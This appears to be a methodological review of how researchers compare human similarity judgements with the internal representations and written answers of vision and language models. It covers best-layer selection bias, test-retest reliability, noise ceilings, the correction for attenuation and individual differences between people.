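If researchers score every layer of a model and report the highest score, that score will be too high on average. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each of which truly agrees with people in 50 per cent of trials, and each layer is scored on 1,000 trials. Chance moves each score up or down by about 1.6 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best layer would score 53.4 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their errors are far from independent and the real bias is smaller, but it is still upward and favours models with more layers.

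Researchers can avoid inflating a layer's score by choosing the layer on one set of items and reporting its score on another, as Mehta and Bonner did. There is no reason to expect an error that favoured a layer on the first set to recur on the second. The two sets should share no items, even in different trials. If "dog" appears in both, a layer that happens to place it well relative to other items benefits both when the layer is chosen and when it is scored.

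Separating the items used for training from those used for testing means discarding much of the data. When Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted models to fit human choices (linear probing), they assigned two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and had to discard every triplet that mixed the two groups. That left about 433,000 triplets for training and 54,000 for testing, so roughly two thirds of the choices went unused. Schiekiera and colleagues also separated items for one analysis, using 80 per cent of the words in their vocabulary for fitting and 20 per cent for testing.

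Many published scores lack this safeguard. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two layers of the unadjusted versions of standard image classifiers and reported the better score on the same choices, which can hardly matter with two candidates and so many trials. Linhardt and colleagues reported the maximum over all layers on the same 2,539 triplets. With that many triplets, chance moves an accuracy of 0.80 by about 0.8 percentage points, so the bias is probably a point or two at most. That is too small to affect their main results, but it makes the ranking of the models unreliable, because the leading model without instruction tuning scored 0.82 and two others scored 0.81. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) selects the best layer separately for each participant. This allows for real differences between people, but each selection uses less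 data and is therefore more affected by chance.

Researchers can also avoid selection bias by reporting the score for every layer, or the average over all of them. The average includes layers that nobody would expect to resemble human judgements, so it isn't comparable with a best-layer score.

### Internal similarities and written answers

Researchers can also ask a language model the question in words and score its reply. This measures something other than the model's internal similarities, because the reply depends on how well the model can interpret the question and use the information in its layers.

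Linhardt and colleagues used both methods on the same models and triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 of their 1,322 raters judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and the majority's choice counted as the human answer. The internal score used the model's cosine similarities. For the prompted score, they asked the model which word was closer and told it to reply with one word. They could ask only the 15 instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests. The results for one family, Qwen-2.5, illustrate the pattern. The figure after each model's name is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in billions.

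| Model | Accuracy of internal similarities | Accuracy of answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2% |

The smallest model's answers were no better than guesses, although its internal similarities matched human judgements as well as the largest model's did. Invalid answers were too rare to explain this. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar gap, with 0.80 for its internal similarities and 0.48 for its answers. These small models evidently contained the similarities that people use, but did not use them when answering. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with moral judgements, where training improved the answers but barely changed the internal similarities.

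The average rater agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time, and the best models equalled this, which Linhardt and colleagues describe as human-level alignment. That is fair as a comparison with one typical person, but a model that always predicted the majority would score 100 per cent, so a model scoring 82 per cent could still have many systematic differences from people. The team looked at triplets on which people largely agreed and every model without instruction tuning chose the other word. Most people matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while the models chose "rat" and "dishwasher". The models may favour things of the same type where people favour things that go together, although the team cautions that a few examples can't establish this.

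In vision, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a similar gap. It tested seven small open models that take pictures and reply in text. When asked to pick the odd one out by meaning, none of them beat the score available from guessing by position. The paper concludes that little of the information in their image-processing parts reaches their answers. Closed commercial models did much better, and even the smallest, GPT-5-Nano, scored above the best image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector) on both meaning and colour. But outsiders cannot inspect the activations of closed models, so they cannot check whether these models' good answers go with human-like internal similarities.

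Schiekiera and colleagues tested how well a model's answers reveal its own internal similarities, without comparing either to human judgements. They showed each model a noun with 16 others, had it pick the two most closely related to it, and repeated this until all 4,999 other nouns had appeared. Two nouns counted as similar if the model tended to pick the same words for both. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.43 with the internal ones across all layers, models and ways of entering the words. When the models instead named five associated words for each noun, the correlation was only 0.18, which the team attributes to sparse data, since a model seldom names the same words for two nouns.

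For comparison, the average of the other seven models' internal similarities correlated at 0.74 with the eighth model's. Other models' internal similarities therefore predicted a model's own better than its answers did. Averaging over all layers understates the best match, but the result is still a reason not to assume that similarities derived from answers reflect the internal ones.

### Matching ratings and matching organisation

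Even among written answers, agreement can mean two things. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, using 240 short sentences. Half were ordinary examples of six types: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. The other half were altered to remove the relevant feature, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Four language models and a final sample of 211 students rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic or concerning.

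The team tested whether the ratings matched by averaging them over all the sentences of a type, which gave 40 numbers for people and 40 for the model, and correlating the two lists. They tested whether the organisation matched by treating each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, calculating the distances between sentences and applying RSA. A model can match people's average ratings without organising the sentences as people do. Suppose people rate one sarcastic sentence 9 for funniness and another 3, and the model does the reverse. The average for the type is 6 in both cases, but the model places each sentence close to different sentences than people do.

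The team ran the comparison with two prompts. In the second, they also asked for a one-sentence justification and said to give no number outside the scale.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Organisation, first prompt | Organisation, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
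| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

For most models, the organisation matched people's less well than the ratings did, which is the result Bollepally and colleagues emphasise. Llama-3.2-3B is more instructive because it shows that neither score can substitute for the other and that a small change of wording can affect only one of them. With the first prompt, its organisation matched people's as well as Mistral's did, although its ratings matched far worse. With the second prompt, its organisation score fell from 0.49 to 0.19 while its rating score hardly changed.

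The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret because the ratings test averages over many sentences, which removes much of the noise that remains in the distances between single sentences. The human comparison doesn't establish the size of the gap either, because the paper gives the agreement in organisation between two halves of the human sample as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs may come from different representations. They cannot test this with their data, because both scores come from outputs and they did not examine any activations.

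The largest comparison of language models on triplets also used the models' answers rather than their activations. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* covers 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. Each made 35,000 anchor choices among the names of 128 objects from THINGS. The team fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's choices, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to match the SPoSE embedding of human choices as closely as possible. The score was the share of variance in the human embedding that the model's map explained, and it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. The team preferred answers because nobody knows which layers of different models make a fair comparison, and because answers let people and models do much the same task. The tasks still differed somewhat, since the people had seen photographs and picked the odd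 one out.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score. With size and other characteristics held constant, instruction-tuned models explained about 13 percentage points more of the variance. Such training may make a model's representations more human-like, but it certainly makes the model better at answering questions, and a score based on answers cannot separate these two effects.

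The internal scores from Linhardt and colleagues suggest that both play a part. Instruction tuning raised internal accuracy from about 0.67 to 0.79 in the Qwen models, but by only a percentage point or two in the Llama models and not at all in OpenELM. Some of Qwen's gain could come from the procedure, because the team gave the original models each word on its own but put the words into a chat format for the tuned models. Schiekiera and colleagues found that surrounding text can change the score considerably.

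### Whether larger models come closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, among networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, size and design were almost unrelated to agreement with human choices. AlexNet, an early network that labels 57 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, predicted 50.5 per cent of the choices. NASNet-L, a much later network that labels 81 per cent correctly, predicted 51.7 per cent. Because people disagree with one another, the highest achievable score is about 67 per cent.

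The training objective made a larger difference. The team compared several ResNet-50 networks that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. Two had learned to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures, and they predicted 47 to 48 per cent of the choices. Two that had learned only from the matching versions predicted about 42 per cent, although they were better at labelling pictures than the first two. Two others, which had learned to solve puzzles such as working out how far a picture had been rotated, predicted about 40 per cent.

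The advantage of large and varied training data was clear only after the team had used linear probing to adjust the models' representations to human choices. One large version of CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, predicted only 46.7 per cent of the choices from its raw similarities, fewer than AlexNet. After probing, it predicted 60.6 per cent, against AlexNet's 53.8. More data of the same kind added little. After probing, all the models trained on captioned pictures scored between 60 and 61.5 per cent, whether the training set had 400 million pictures or 6.6 billion.

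Later work on vision largely supports the idea that the training objective matters. The networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on a few broad classes matched people better than much larger networks did. However, the eight classes used for one of their best results came from CLIP, so that result may reflect CLIP's data as well as the simpler objective. *More Accurate, Less Human* also finds that accuracy does not by itself make models more human-like at any scale, though some training recipes produce models that are both accurate and human-like.

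The ranking of the models also depends on the task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the encoder that best matched people on colour was only average on meaning, while CLIP was the best on meaning but unremarkable on colour. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found a similar pattern within THINGS. Models trained on captioned pictures did well on triplets where the choice depended on animals, but their raw similarities were among the worst where it depended on vehicles.

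In language models, the effect of size depends on what researchers measure. Linhardt and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect on internal similarities, and the best of the models without instruction tuning had only 450 million parameters. But the models' answers became clearly more accurate with size. Sanders and colleagues collected ratings of rocks from models that take both pictures and text, and larger models also tended to match people better there, with some exceptions.

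In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, model size correlated with the score at 0.45, but it explained nothing further once the analysis included instruction tuning, layer width and other characteristics. Size may still matter, since wider layers make a model larger. Bollepally and colleagues saw no consistent improvement with size across Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, but these models were from different generations, so their training also differed.

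On current evidence, the finding that scale hardly matters holds for models' internal similarities but not for their answers. The evidence on internal similarities is more limited for language models, because the largest one Linhardt and colleagues tested had nine billion parameters.

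## How repeated sessions with the same people are handled

Suppose a model's internal similarities correlate at 0.40 with one person's judgements. The model may organise the items differently from that person, or the person's judgements may vary so much between sessions that no model could score much higher. A single session cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not show how much the person's answers would change if they repeated the task. Researchers therefore have some people do the task twice and compare the two sets of answers.

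### Why a person's answers change

Some of the change between sessions is random error. A participant might click the wrong picture, guess between two options that seem equally good, or place a picture slightly further left than last time. These errors scatter around the same underlying judgement, so they tend to cancel out over many repeats.

Other changes push many answers in the same direction. Attention fades towards the end of a long session. A participant's criterion can also drift. Someone may group a dog with a wolf in one session because both are animals, and with a toy dog in the next because both look like dogs. The use of a rating scale can drift too, partly because people who rate one pair at a time cannot see their earlier ratings (Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2012, *Inverse MDS*). Learning has a similar effect, because someone who has seen the whole set knows how different its items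 can be and may notice features that they missed at first.

Memory makes a participant's answers in two sessions more alike. A participant who remembers grouping the dog with the cat can repeat that answer without comparing the animals again, which makes their judgements look more consistent than they are. A longer wait between sessions weakens memory but gives participants more time to learn or change their minds, so no interval avoids both problems.

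Dehn, Maiello and colleagues (2025), in *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin*, checked whether participants learned a shared strategy between two sessions. In each session, sixteen people arranged 3D prints of 30 cells from the lining of a tadpole's nose, enlarged a thousand times, on a workbench so that similar shapes lay close together. In the half hour between sessions, they rated the same cells on eight features, such as size and spikiness. If the ratings had taught everyone to use those features, people's arrangements should have agreed more in the second session. Agreement between people was 0.61 in the first session and 0.58 in the second, a difference well within chance. A shared change of strategy is therefore unlikely, although this check would not detect people changing in different directions.

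### Reliability and the correction for noise

The standard way to quantify consistency treats each measured value as a sum, x = t + e. Here t is the part that would recur in every session and e is the error in this one. Across all the pairs of items, the reliability of a session is the share of variance that comes from t:

reliability = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)].

If t has a variance of 6 and e has a variance of 4, the reliability is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.60. Nobody can observe t, but the correlation between two sessions, called the test-retest reliability, estimates this ratio as long as the errors have the same variance in both sessions and are unrelated to each other and to t.

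Split-half reliability needs only one session. Researchers divide a person's trials into two halves, compute a similarity matrix from each half and correlate the two. If the person's judgements drift during the session, the correlation between the first and second halves will be lower. Comparing odd-numbered trials with even-numbered ones makes the person appear more consistent, because both sets contain the same drift. Neither comparison measures changes from one day to the next. "Split-half" can also mean comparing two halves of a group of people, which measures how well one group's average would predict another's.

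Averaging several sessions leaves t as it was but divides the variance of the error by the number of sessions. With variances of 6 and 4, the average of two sessions has a reliability of 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. In general, if one session has reliability r, the average of k sessions has reliability

rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With k = 2, it also converts a split-half correlation, which gives the reliability of only half the data, into the reliability of the full data.

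Noise in the human data lowers the correlation with a model, an effect known as attenuation. If both sides contain noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability).

A network with fixed weights usually returns the same vectors each time it processes the same picture, so its reliability is 1. The corrected correlation is therefore the observed correlation divided by the square root of the human reliability. A chatbot's written answers, however, can vary from run to run.

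Suppose one person's two sessions correlate at 0.60, and the model correlates at 0.45 with the average of the two. The average has a reliability of 0.75, so the corrected correlation is 0.45/√0.75 = 0.52. From this value one can calculate what the model's correlation would be with more or fewer sessions.

| Sessions in the average | Reliability | Expected correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
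| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The same model and person can thus produce any score from 0.40 to nearly 0.52, depending only on how much data the researcher collected. A model that scores 0.48 in one study is therefore not necessarily better than a model that scores 0.40 in another. Within a single study, the correction cannot change which model scores highest, because it divides every model's score by the same number.

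The derivation assumes Pearson's coefficient. Researchers also apply the correction to Spearman's, where it is an approximation.

### How consistent people are

Kriegeskorte and Mur had four women judge the similarity of 12 shapes in two 45-minute sessions, two to four days apart. In each session, the women dragged pictures on a screen to arrange sets of shapes on a flat surface, place one shape at a chosen distance from another, and sort pictures of pairs along a line from most to least similar. The test-retest correlation was 0.93 for arranging sets and between 0.92 and 0.93 for the other two methods.

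That figure probably overstates how consistent each woman was. Kriegeskorte and Mur calculated reliability in two ways, by averaging the four women's matrices before correlating the sessions and by correlating each woman's sessions before averaging. The significance test that accompanies the 0.93 belongs to the first calculation. Averaging over people removes noise just as averaging over sessions does. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four people with the same underlying judgements would reach 0.93 as a group if each of them had a reliability of only about 0.77. (If their underlying judgements differed, each would need a somewhat higher one.)

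A different problem affects the tadpole cells. Dehn and colleagues give an average within-person agreement of 0.87, against 0.66 between people. To get the first figure, they correlated each session with an average that already included it. A session always resembles an average that contains it. If two sessions correlate at r, each of them correlates with their average at

√[(1 + r)/2],

so even two unrelated sessions would score 0.71. A score of 0.87 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.51 between the sessions themselves. The participants were still consistent to some degree, but much less so than 0.87 suggests.

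In *Processing bimodal stimuli*, participants rated the dissimilarity of pairs of coloured, tilted bars from 1 to 9. Over three sessions, each person rated all 435 pairs twice, with the two bars in reverse order the second time. The study describes the agreement between a person's two ratings as good and the agreement between people as only fair. Because the order changed, the agreement between a person's two ratings counts any real asymmetry as error. Tversky's participants, for example, judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. If someone's judgements of the bars are asymmetric in the same way, their two ratings will differ even without a mistake.

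People can agree little with one another even when each of them is consistent. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* asked people to arrange words by meaning, by sound or by spelling. The average correlation between two participants' matrices was 0.235 for meaning, and only about 0.08 for sound and for spelling. The study attributes these low correlations to differences between people, since they were similar among participants who had completed many arrangements. It also compared participants with themselves, which distinguishes differences between people from noise more directly.

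Averaging many people's judgements can give a highly reliable result even when individuals agree only weakly. If the judgements of 50 people correlate with one another at 0.235, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.94. If they correlate at only 0.08, the reliability is still 0.81. A model that correlates well with such an average matches what the group has in common, but may not closely resemble any one member's judgements.

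Brain recordings show the same mixture of common and personal structure. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned the same people on two days and found that each person's brain represented a set of objects in its own stable way. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* also reports stable patterns specific to each observer. Some of the variation between people that looks like noise would therefore recur if researchers tested the same people again.

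### Three ways to combine sessions

Researchers can average a person's judgements over sessions and correlate the model with the average. This correlation estimates how well the model matches the stable part of the judgements, and the estimate improves with more sessions. In the earlier example, it is 0.45 with two sessions and approaches 0.52 as more are added.

Researchers can instead correlate the model with each session and average the correlations. This estimates how well the model matches a typical single session. In the example, the result is about 0.40 however many sessions there are, because each correlation still includes the noise from its session. More sessions only make the estimate more precise. Both 0.40 and 0.45 are valid, but readers can't compare a paper's result with others if the paper doesn't say which method it used.

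When averaging correlations, researchers usually convert each one to Fisher's z first:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

The researchers use Fisher's method to convert the correlations to z values, average those, and convert the result back. They do this because chance moves a correlation near 0 much more than one near 1, but moves z by about the same amount everywhere. For correlations of 0.35 and 0.45, the plain average and Fisher's method both give 0.40. For 0.20 and 0.80, the plain average is 0.50 and Fisher's method gives 0.57. At a correlation of exactly 1, z is infinite, so scores based on very few items need some adjustment first.

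The third option is a multilevel model, also known as a mixed-effects model. It treats the score of person p in session s as

zₚₛ = μ + uₚ + eₚₛ,

where μ is the average over all people, uₚ is how far this person usually lies above or below it, and eₚₛ is how far this session departs from the person's usual score. Fitting the model gives an estimate of μ with a suitable margin of error, and also estimates how much people differ and how much sessions differ within a person. It can handle people who completed different numbers of sessions. But its μ is still an average of single-session scores, so it stays near 0.40 in the example unless researchers correct it for noise.

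Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) used this approach for repeated trials in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. Their 864 participants each completed 12 trials, ranking six pairs of faces by dissimilarity in each. The team calculated Spearman's coefficient between the model and the person for every trial, converted it to z and compared the face-recognition models with a mixed-effects analysis. A coefficient from six pairs is very noisy. If a person and a model differ only in the order of two neighbouring pairs, it falls from 1 to 0.94. A model's average score is therefore lower than the same data would give after averaging over people, and it can only be interpreted by comparison with a benchmark calculated in the same way.

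### Why ten people with five sessions are not fifty observations

Ten people who each complete five sessions produce 50 scores. A researcher who treats these as 50 independent observations will claim too much precision, because the five scores from one person tend to be alike. If the sample happens to include someone whose judgements are close to the model's, all five of that person's scores will be high.

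The intraclass correlation measures how alike the model's scores are across sessions with the same person, with one score per session. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between people, var(u)/[var(u) + var(e)]. It differs from the test-retest reliability in the earlier example, which describes the similarities of item pairs within one person.

Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.5, and set the total variance of the scores to 1. Differences between people then contribute 0.5, which averaging over ten people reduces to 0.05. Differences between sessions contribute the other 0.5, which averaging over 50 sessions reduces to 0.01. The variance of the overall mean is 0.06, as it would be with 1/0.06 = 16.7 independent observations. For n people with m sessions each and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the general formula is

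effective number = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 50 scores from the ten people count as about 17 independent observations, and the true margin of error is about 1.7 times what the researcher would calculate by treating all 50 as independent. The scores would count as 28 observations if the correlation were 0.2, and as 12 if it were 0.8. Extra sessions with the same people soon add little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten people can never count as more than 20 observations, however many sessions they attend, whereas 50 people with one session each count as 50.

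This arithmetic assumes that the goal is to generalise to other people. For a claim about the people tested, it is better to run many sessions with each. For the brain-recording part of the THINGS data, Hebart and colleagues scanned three people in 12 main sessions each, and recorded four others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. They regard each participant as a replication of the whole experiment. An effect that appears separately in all three scanned people is unlikely to be noise, but three people are too few to estimate how common it is.

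### Upper and lower noise ceilings

A noise ceiling estimates the best score any model could reach with the available data. When people have repeated the task, researchers can calculate it from each person's own reliability. More often, they have one matrix per person and estimate the ceiling from how well people agree with one another. The ideal model would then be the average matrix of an unlimited number of people. Because that average can't be measured, researchers commonly use a method that Hamed Nili and colleagues published in 2014, which sets lower and upper bounds on the ceiling.

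For the upper bound, researchers correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, including that person's, and average the results. The result is too high because each person's noise is in both of the matrices being correlated. Leaving the person out of the average gives the lower bound, which is too low because the average of the others still contains noise that an ideal model would not have.

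Suppose ten people's matrices share one underlying matrix, differ only by independent errors, and correlate with one another at 0.25. The ideal model would correlate with each person's matrix at √0.25 = 0.50. The expected lower and upper bounds on this ceiling are 0.43 and 0.57. With 100 people, they narrow to 0.49 and 0.51, so a large sample gives a good estimate of the ceiling even though each person's data are just as noisy.

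The upper bound is misleading when data are unreliable. If the matrices contain only noise, the lower bound is 0, as it should be, but the upper bound is about 1/√n for n people, or 0.50 for four people and 0.25 for sixteen. A researcher who saw only the upper bound could conclude that noise from four people had structure for a model to explain.

Ceilings are also reported in different units. Hebart and colleagues showed 100 test pictures once in each of the 12 scanning sessions and calculated how much of the variance in each voxel's response came from the pictures. For responses averaged over all 12 showings, the ceiling reached 80 per cent of the variance in early visual areas, equivalent to a correlation of √0.80 ≈ 0.89. For a single showing, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a ceiling of only about 25 per cent of the variance in the same voxels. Because the repeats came in separate sessions,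 any change from one session to the next counts as noise in these figures.

### The urban-scene study

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) illustrates both the ceiling and the correction for attenuation. Tan and Deng reanalysed scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) from people who had looked at street scenes in Berlin. Each person saw every scene nine times in one visit, each time before rating it on a different scale, such as beauty or safety. Tan and Deng used 55 scenes and 61 of the 63 participants, and compared the geometry of the brain responses with that of vision models.

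The researchers first had to correct for noise, which makes two scenes appear some distance apart even when they evoke identical responses, because each measured response contains a different error. They divided each scene's trials into three groups and multiplied the difference between two scenes in one group by the difference between them in another. Independent errors cancel on average in these products, so the expected distance is zero when the scenes evoke the same response. The average distance was 0.007 before the picture appeared and 1.62 from 150 to 300 milliseconds after the marker for its onset.

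Brain activity before the picture appeared cannot depend on the scene, so that period also served as a test of the ceilings. The lower bound was 0.000 and the upper bound was 0.128, the values expected from pure noise in 61 people (1/√61 = 0.128). Tan and Deng therefore used only the lower bound, which was 0.193 in the main period of analysis, from 150 to 500 milliseconds.

The model closest to the brain data was a version of DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels. Its correlation with individual participants averaged 0.098, or 51 per cent of the lower bound. Its correlation with the average matrix of all 61 people was 0.390, about four times higher, entirely because averaging the matrices first reduced noise and individual differences.

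To correct the second figure, Tan and Deng correlated the average matrices of two halves of the group and got 0.578. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.732 for the whole group, so the corrected correlation is 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456. This is a little lower than the 51 per cent because that figure comes from dividing by a lower bound, which makes a model look slightly better than it is. With the corrected correlation, the best model accounts for about a fifth of the reliable variance (0.456² = 0.21).

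Each participant visited only once, so these reliabilities measure agreement between people. If a participant's brain responded to the scenes in a consistent but unusual way, the calculation treats the unusual part as noise. The 0.456 therefore estimates how well the model matches the part of the brain response that the 61 people share.

Although 0.098 is a small number, comparing it with the ceiling shows that the model captures a real but limited part of the common geometry. Noise does not explain the remaining gap, because the ceiling already allows for it. Some of the gap comes from simple edge information. A program that measures only the strength of edges in different directions reached 36 per cent of the ceiling, and combining it with DINOv2 raised the total to 57 per cent.

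The study also shows that a model can predict people's ratings well without matching the geometry of their brain activity. SigLIP SO400M, a network trained on pictures with text, predicted the ratings best. Its predictions for new scenes correlated at 0.87 with the real ratings, yet its geometry reached only 21 per cent of the brain ceiling, the lowest of all the image-based descriptions. The participants' own ratings reached only 14 per cent. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, because the group averages had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.98. More likely, the first half-second of brain activity follows how a street looks more than how people judge it, so a poor match with EEG at that stage does not count against a model of the judgements.

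### What the THINGS ceiling measures

The ceiling of about two thirds for the THINGS odd-one-out choices also comes from agreement between people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculated it from a part of the data in which 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. For each person and triplet, they checked whether the person's answer matched the most common answer among the other 29. It did in 67.8 per cent of cases.

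Hebart and colleagues used a slightly different calculation, the share of people who gave the most popular answer, which was between 67.7 and 68.9 per cent in three sets of triplets. As they note, this slightly overestimates the ceiling, for the same reason as the upper bound does: each person helps to decide which answer is the most popular. If 30 people chose at random among three items, the most popular item would still get about 42 per cent of the choices on average, instead of 33.

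Neither figure measures how consistent one person is. Suppose 68 per cent of people reject the van from a triplet and 32 per cent reject the cat. Each person might give the same answer every time, or everyone might be undecided and reject the van with a probability of 0.68 each time. In the second case, a person's two answers would match only 56 per cent of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). The ceiling is 68 per cent in both cases, but in the first a separate model for each person could in principle be right every time, while in the second no model could do better than 68 per cent.

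Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet twice. Choices were 86.3 per cent consistent within a person, compared with 68 per cent between people. They conclude that models of individual participants could explain much that a single model for everyone cannot.

Memory makes the size of that gain uncertain. The second showing came only 16 to 20 trials after the first, or about a minute at the task's typical pace. Some participants must have remembered their answers, so Hebart and colleagues call 86.3 per cent an upper bound. The 18-point gap between the two figures therefore reflects both lasting differences between people and memory of recent answers. Repeating the trials after several days would show how much of the gap lasts.

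A model of one person can match that person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so repeat agreement isn't the ceiling for the model. If someone rejects the van with a probability of 0.9, their two answers match 82 per cent of the time, but a model that always rejects the van matches their answer 90 per cent of the time. The model does better because only one of the two answers being compared contains noise.

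When guessing earns points, it is fairer to subtract the guessing rate from both the score and the ceiling before comparing them, since a model no better than chance then scores zero. After adjustment to human choices, the large CLIP model predicted 60.6 per cent of them, which is 89 per cent of the 67.8 per cent ceiling. Guessing alone gives 33.3 per cent, so the model covers 27.3 of the 34.5 points between guessing and the ceiling, or 79 per cent.

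### When the correction misleads

With only two sessions, the correction depends on a single correlation between them. In the earlier example, the model correlated at 0.45 with the two-session average, and a correlation of 0.60 between sessions gave a corrected value of 0.52. If the true correlation between sessions were 0.40, the corrected value would be 0.60, and if it were 0.80, the corrected value would be 0.48. Reporting 0.52 without a margin of error hides this uncertainty. Dividing by the square root of the reliability also enlarges every error in the original score, including any bias from choosing the best layer on the same data.

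When reliability is very low, the corrected value can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Tan and Deng ran into this when they tested whether the brain's geometry depended on the rating a person was about to give. They compared the geometries before two different ratings and divided their similarity by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. The result should have been 1 if the coming rating made no difference, and less than 1 if it did. It was 1.06 overall, and 1.22 from 300 to 500 milliseconds, where the reliability within a rating scale was only 0.084. Tan and Deng found no sign that the rating mattered, but acknowledge that the upward bias could hide an effect of about the same size.

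Errors that are not independent between sessions bias the correction even in large samples. If participants remember their earlier answers, they repeat their errors, and the correlation between sessions includes those errors as if they were part of the stable judgement. The estimated reliability is then too high and the correction too small. If memory raised the correlation between sessions from 0.60 to 0.80 in the example, the corrected score would be 0.48 instead of 0.52, even if the model's correlation stayed the same.

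Conditions that every participant shares can have a similar effect. In the Berlin recordings, each scene belonged to one of two blocks, which were the same for everyone. Brain signals differed between the blocks for reasons unrelated to the scenes, so scenes from different blocks looked more dissimilar in every participant, which raised the agreement between people. Before Tan and Deng removed the average difference between blocks, a matrix recording only each scene's block correlated with the brain data at 78 per cent of the noise ceiling. Afterwards that correlation was about zero, and the ceiling fell from 0.281 to 0.193. If they had left the block effect in, every vision model would have seemed further from the ceiling than it was, because no model had information about the order of the experiment.

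Real change between sessions has the opposite effect to memory. If people learn to see the items differently, the correlation between sessions falls even though neither session contains much error. The formula treats the change as noise and overcorrects. The corrected score estimates how well the model matches whatever stayed the same, which may not describe how the person saw the items in either session. Comparing the model with each session separately can reveal such a change, particularly if the model's score moves in the same direction for most participants.

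## How differences between people, test items and model runs are handled

Testing each person in more sessions gives a more precise estimate of their judgements but does not remove the differences between people. Most studies nevertheless average judgements over people before comparing them with a model, and the average can have a geometry that no individual in the sample has.

### An average that describes nobody

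Suppose people judge a strawberry, a banana, a red fire engine and a yellow school bus. Half of them group the items by kind, with the two fruits together and the two vehicles together. The other half group them by colour. Each person gives the same answers every time.

| Pair | People who go by kind | People who go by colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry–banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fire engine–school bus | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
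| Strawberry–fire engine | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Banana–school bus | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strawberry–school bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banana–fire engine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that weights kind and colour equally has the similarities in the last column. It correlates at 1 with the average and at 0.50 with every person. A model that uses kind alone correlates at 0.50 with the average, at 1 with half of the people and at −0.50 with the rest. The equal-weight model scores higher whether researchers correlate each model with the average (1 against 0.50) or average its correlations with individuals (0.50 against 0.25), but only the kind-only model organises the items as any of the people do. A noise ceiling does not reveal this, because no single geometry can have an average correlation above 0.50 with these people, and the equal-weight model reaches that limit.

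The split does show in the correlations between people, which are 1 within each half and −0.50 across the halves. Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick warned in 1963 that the "average person" may resemble no participant, and they used a form of scaling to look for distinct viewpoints instead.

### How far people differ over common concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept a population holds. They asked 1,799 people about either ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person was given one target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target. Every question came up twice.

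Marti and colleagues found that people repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, but put agreement between two people at 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across concepts. They conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The 50 per cent can't be a plain percentage of matching answers. If a share p of people picks one of two options, two people chosen at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so no concept could score 33 per cent. If the figure is corrected for chance, people match more than 50 per cent of the time.

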